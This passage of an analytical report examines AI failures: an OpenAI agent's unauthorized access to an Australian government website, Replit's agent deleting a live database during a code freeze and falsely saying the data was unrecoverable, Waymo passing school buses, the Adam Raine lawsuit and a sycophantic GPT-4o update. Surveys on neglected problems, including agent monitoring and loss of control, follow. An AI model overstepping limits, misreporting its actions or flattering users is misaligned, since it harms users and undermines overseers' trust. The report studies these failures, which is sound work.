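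Either OpenAI or Services Australia could have stopped the Medicare breach with known methods, so both had an application gap. OpenAI could have restricted where the agent could go and monitored what it did there, and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company says it has now strengthened both kinds of control. Services Australia could have repaired or retired an old website. Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". It became known because OpenAI reported it by email, and he agreed that it might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

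It is less certain that the breach was legal. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but its evidence is that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't settle whether one occurred. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

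On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model.

The recommendation on incident reporting only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Some news reports still presented the reporting duty as settled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, for example,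 says that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report such incidents immediately. The government has said it wants AI safety legislation in 2027, so the gap in the rules remained at the end of November 2026.

Marles said the review shows that Australia already has "really good cybersecurity protections", but the government did not publish it in full, so outsiders can't check his claim against the evidence.

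### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning that the agent must not change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which by his account held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he tried and got it back.

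Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and said this should never have been possible. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened inside it.

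Lemkin's project lacked a long-established safeguard. Software companies normally keep a separate copy of a database for development, so that a programmer's mistake can't affect the data customers rely on. They also limit which accounts may delete live data. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to a language model. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete live data, the command would have failed whatever the model generated.

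Lemkin noticed the loss almost at once and made it public himself. Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The speed of the response suggests that these safeguards were well known and inexpensive. It also fits the earlier prediction about commercial motives, since the harm fell on a paying customer with a large audience.

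### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing, the school district had counted 19 cases involving Waymo taxis by late November, a few months into the school year.

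Some of those cases came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools at the times children get on and off buses, and Waymo declined. In December 2025 it filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, consisting of a software update that Waymo said it had already installed in November. The district reported further cases after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own inquiry. Nobody had reported an injury from the passes that led to the recall.

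Waymo had a plain legal rule to follow, so nobody had to decide what safe behaviour was. It is less clear whether the company had a method for making its software follow the rule reliably. The software has to recognise a bus from many angles, detect whether its signals are on, and respond correctly if they come on when the car is already close. The failures that continued after the update suggest that Waymo either misunderstood the fault or did not test the repair in enough situations. Neither would prove a research gap, because more testing with real buses might have been enough. Keeping the taxis away from schools for a few hours a day was a known safeguard that did not require better software.

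An active regulator made a difference here. NHTSA began investigating within weeks of the video, could demand records from Waymo, and published the recall, so other cities could learn about the fault. Bus cameras also gave the school district evidence that didn't depend on the company. By contrast, Services Australia had no detection of its own and received no prompt report from OpenAI.

But the regulator acted after the taxis were on the road, and the illegal passes continued after it opened its investigation and after the recall. Waymo's average rate of injury crashes is also much lower than that of human drivers, and this case does not contradict that.

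### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in San Francisco. They allege that over several months ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discussed methods of suicide with their son, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help.

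OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its protections in breach of the terms of use, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Both sides rely on chat records, so they mainly dispute what the conversations meant and who was responsible for his death. When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had ruled on whether the product was defective or contributed to his death.

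On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a published statement that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against its training. The statement is evidence about the safeguards in general and does not establish what happened in this case, but the weakness it describes matters most for the heaviest users.

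If the complaint is right about the flagged messages, OpenAI could detect the danger and did not act on it, so part of the failure was an application gap. It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done, because telling a parent may save one child but expose another to abuse at home, and a false alarm may discourage someone from seeking help again. The difficulty of keeping a model's behaviour reliable over months of conversation was at least partly a research gap.

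In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can notify parents when its systems detect signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. In October it reported that a new version of its model gave at least 65% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. The company measured this itself, and fewer bad answers in a test don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

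A related failure shows more clearly how unsafe behaviour can get through a company's tests. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily, including when they described harmful plans. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update came out, so it cannot have contributed to his death, but his parents allege that earlier versions of GPT-4o were also designed to please users at the expense of safety.

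OpenAI explained in May that it had begun to reward the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs up. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although researchers had published tests for it by 2023. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

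Customers' approval contributed to this failure. The earlier argument about commercial motives depends on companies fixing the faults customers notice, but many people like being flattered. A company that trains a model on customers' reactions can make it less safe for some of the people who rated it highly.

### The gaps in the five cases

| Case | Gap | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly application, partly research | OpenAI had monitoring but did not use it on these tests; no training method made every agent respect its limits |
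| Medicare portal | Application, disclosure and rule | OpenAI left out safeguards and waited 29 days after documenting the breach; Australia had no specific duty to report AI incidents |
| Replit | Application | Separate databases and limited permissions were standard practice |
| Waymo | Application, possibly research | Waymo could have avoided schools at bus times; it is unclear why the first repair failed |
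| Adam Raine | Application if the allegations are true, partly research | The complaint alleges that nobody acted on flagged messages; safeguards weakened in long conversations |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Application | OpenAI lacked a release test for a known fault |

Application gaps appear in every row, but this may partly reflect how people investigate failures. Once investigators know what went wrong, they can nearly always find an existing measure that would have stopped it, even if nobody could have known beforehand which of many measures to choose. The case for an application gap is strongest for Replit and Hugging Face, where the missing safeguard was standard practice or already in use elsewhere in the company.

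These five cases cannot show how often AI systems fail or which gap is most common. Each became famous because someone noticed a failure, so the selection leaves out every time a safeguard worked. Three of the five involve OpenAI, but that could be because it has more users, runs more agents or has faced more scrutiny than its competitors.

Even OpenAI's own search doesn't establish how often such incidents happen. By October 2026 the company had reviewed billions of test and training runs and notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If there were 100 incidents in 2 billion runs, the rate would be one in 20 million. That would be little reassurance, because most of those runs may never have had a chance to reach an outside system, the review was still going on, and other developers may not have searched their records as thoroughly.

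## Which safety problems organisations and experts say are neglected

Surveys of companies give a broader picture than famous failures do, because thousands of firms use AI without making the news. Surveys of experts add opinions on which problems deserve more work. Neither kind of survey measures neglect directly, because respondents rarely know how much work others are doing.

### What organisations report

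McKinsey and Stanford HAI surveyed business leaders about responsible AI in 2024 and again in 2025, with these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible-AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| *Of the firms with incidents:* | | |
| Had one or two | 42% | 29% |
| Had three to five | 30% | 50% |
| Had six or more | 24% | 21% |
| Rated their response "excellent" | 28% | 18% |
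| Rated their response "good" | 39% | 24% |

The first survey had more than 750 respondents, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, so the 8% with incidents were about 60 respondents. The second covered about 500 organisations, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), so the 8% with incidents were only about 40 firms. With groups this small, the fall in "excellent" ratings could easily be chance, and the rise in firms with three to five incidents is borderline. The fall from 67% to 42% in the share that rated their response either excellent or good is harder to attribute to chance.

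Respondents to the second survey were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. They know what their firms do, but they have a reason to report policies and overlook incidents, and they can't count mistakes that staff fix without telling anyone. No Chinese organisations took part, so the results leave out one of the world's largest AI industries.

The lower ratings could mean that firms now handle incidents worse, or that they have learned what a good response involves. Record-keeping may have improved. In the first survey, 5% of the firms with incidents didn't know how many they had had, and in the second none gave that answer, though 5% is only about three firms. But if respondents had simply become stricter, they would probably have marked down the rest of their safety work too. Instead, the average score for responsible-AI practices rose from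 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. Firms may have written policies faster than they learned to use them in an emergency.

The second survey also compared the risks that firms consider relevant with those they actively work to reduce. Inaccurate output was considered relevant by 74% of firms, and 71% were working to reduce it. For unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%, so at least a third of the firms that saw this risk were not actively working to reduce it. Only 7% considered physical safety relevant, probably because few of the firms use AI to control machinery.

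When firms named their main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% chose gaps in knowledge and training, 48% chose budgets and 38% chose technical limitations. This suggests that these firms more often have trouble applying existing methods than lack the methods themselves. McKinsey reports an average score of 2.6 for firms that give responsibility to AI governance roles or internal auditors, and 1.8 for firms where nobody is clearly responsible. However, McKinsey has a commercial interest because it sells advice on such matters, and the difference may arise because richer firms can afford both the staff and better practices. Firms also seem cautious about agents, since 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using them at full scale.

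### What experts want studied

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security deserves funding. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided the field into 105 research areas, and respondents rated the importance and tractability of those they knew from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

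| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
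| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 57 | Interaction between people and AI | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 5 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Fifty-three of the 515 invited researchers rated at least one area, so most scores depend on a few people. If one of the three who rated the top area's importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have dropped to sixth place. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated that area and largely agreed.

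The score leaves out how much work is already under way. If 500 people study one problem and five study another with the same score, the next researcher will probably achieve more on the second. Leading developers already test their models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, so these areas may be important and tractable without being the most neglected. O'Brien and colleagues still consider such testing underfunded relative to its importance.

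Security work shows that a problem can score low and still be important. Respondents gave access control one of the highest importance ratings but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Similarly, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, lists shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response among the most cost-effective priorities, while the most important ones tend to require governments or large institutions.

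Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank, including robot safety and everything on fairness, privacy and accountability. Many researchers were working on fairness, and Stanford HAI counted 462 papers on fairness and bias at six conferences in 2025, but few of these researchers answered the survey. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and social research from the start, and recruited mainly people who had written the technical papers cited in their list of topics. Of the respondents who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science.

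A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about harms instead of research. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could change their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons (the Delphi method). They still disagreed widely about priorities. When each chose three top concerns from 24 risks, only 27% included the most popular choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

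Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th by expected severity. The two rankings come from different groups, because everyone could choose a risk as a top concern but only experts on that risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may also miss some of what worries experts.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if AI safety practices don't change. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which are very different events. The estimates also don't measure neglect, since thousands of people may already be working on a severe risk.

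### Missing evidence

Lloyd's Register Foundation, the engineering-safety charity, started from the use of AI in infrastructure and industry. Its *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI* argues that few AI systems are finished when they are deployed, because new effects can emerge throughout their lives. The literature review by Coldicutt and colleagues informed this project, and *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) set out the foundation's position at the halfway point. The foundation expected to launch the full review in June 2026.

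In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt says that buyers often don't know enough about the AI they buy. For example, a water company may not know what data trained its fault detector or who labelled it, so it can't assess the risks properly. Coldicutt also argues that technical checks miss effects on workers' mental health and on communities near mines and data centres. She wants more disclosure from suppliers and more work on narrow and small models, which may be easier to assure. Infrastructure, workers and the environment were the literature review's themes from the start, so it can't show that they are more neglected than, say, education.

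Research on industrial uses is active but uneven. Hawkins and McDermid, in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, use examples such as autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots to explain how companies can manage the risks. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, identifies research needed before the nuclear industry adopts AI and notes that several of these topics concern the whole AI industry. DEMM's *‘Ask the right questions’* reports that RAND Europe mapped the evidence on new technology and worker safety and found it patchy.

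In their 2026 report on general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Most risk management remains voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This narrower scope doesn't imply that the omitted problems are solved or unimportant.

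### A test for neglect

A problem is neglected if many people are exposed to it, it could cause serious harm, it gets little research or regulation, and more work would help. Wide exposure can partly make up for lower severity, and vice versa. For example, a failure that could kill thousands matters even if few people use the system. The table applies this test to seven problems, and its verdicts are judgements based on incomplete evidence.

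| Problem | Exposure and possible harm | Existing research and rules | What could help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Every system in use; faults can go unnoticed for years | Good accident rates for one taxi company, none for chatbots | Incident reports combined with figures on use | Neglected |
| Interactions between agents | Growing use; break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face | 45 of 2,328 safety papers at three conferences | Tests of whole groups; monitoring of their messages | Probably neglected |
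| Human over-reliance | Very wide; missed diagnoses, insecure code | Several trials, mostly with written cases or short tasks | Warnings about unreliable advice, which helped doctors in one trial | Probably neglected |
| Specialised scientific models | Few hazardous models; possibly very many deaths | Safeguards on about 3% of biological models | Risk assessment before release | Neglected for the hazardous few |
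| Physical control of laboratory equipment | Unknown number of laboratories; fires, toxic gas | Interlocks and workplace law, but no accident rates | Published incidents per hour of operation | Not clearly neglected |
| Deployers without safety staff | Probably many small firms; harm depends on the use | Little research on whether deployers add safeguards | Safe default settings; a named person in charge | Neglected |
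| Vulnerable chatbot users | Over a million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT; death | No papers on chatbot addiction or relationships among 9,439 from major institutions | Tests of long conversations; access to usage data for researchers | Neglected |

There is a strong case that the safety of vulnerable chatbot users is neglected, although research on it has begun. Stanford HAI describes an analysis of over 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community of people who use Replika, a companion chatbot. The analysis identified six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Because the excerpts came from a single community, they can't show how common such harms are. Another study tested four models and found that they encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries (for example, by directing the user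 to other people). Stanford HAI notes that most safety frameworks cover false or toxic output but miss harms that develop over the course of a relationship.

Over-reliance is harder to judge because experts rate it so differently. Interaction between people and AI ranked 57th out of 76 in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, while the experts in the Delphi study judged health care highly vulnerable to over-reliance. A threshold of 100 deaths may lead people to think of single disasters. But one extra death a year from misplaced trust in AI in each of 200 hospitals would also pass that threshold, even if none of them made the news.

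Experts also disagree about how much deployers can do. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers and users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. That is probably right for a model that helps someone design a weapon, but less convincing for the office assistant that sends emails without anyone reading them first, because one setting would fix that.

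Physical control of laboratory equipment has the weakest case for being called neglected, because conventional safeguards already exist and the National Academies have set out a research agenda for the unsolved parts. Published accident rates could still change this conclusion.

### Present harms and loss of control

Experts who define "safety" differently tend to see different problems as neglected. Some critics in the review by Coldicutt and colleagues doubt that anyone can use today's AI safely. Coldicutt emphasises the people AI already harms, such as low-paid workers who label data and communities short of clean water.

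Researchers who worry more about loss of control can cite the high scores for tests of deception and for monitoring agents. The conference counts support their view less clearly, because few papers cover controlling untrustworthy models but many cover alignment training.

Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has the same expected toll as a harm that kills 10,000 people every year. Someone who accepts that probability has reason to treat the two as equally urgent, but a critic may consider the probability a guess and prioritise the deaths already happening.

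Experts might now rate loss-of-control risks higher than they did in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, which closed in March 2025, or the Delphi study, which took place late that year. Both came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a limited loss of control with real victims.

The two groups don't always compete for the same money, because some work helps with both. Better monitoring of agents could detect both an assistant that deletes a customer's data and a model that tries to escape its developer's control. But tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon don't help the people who label its training data.
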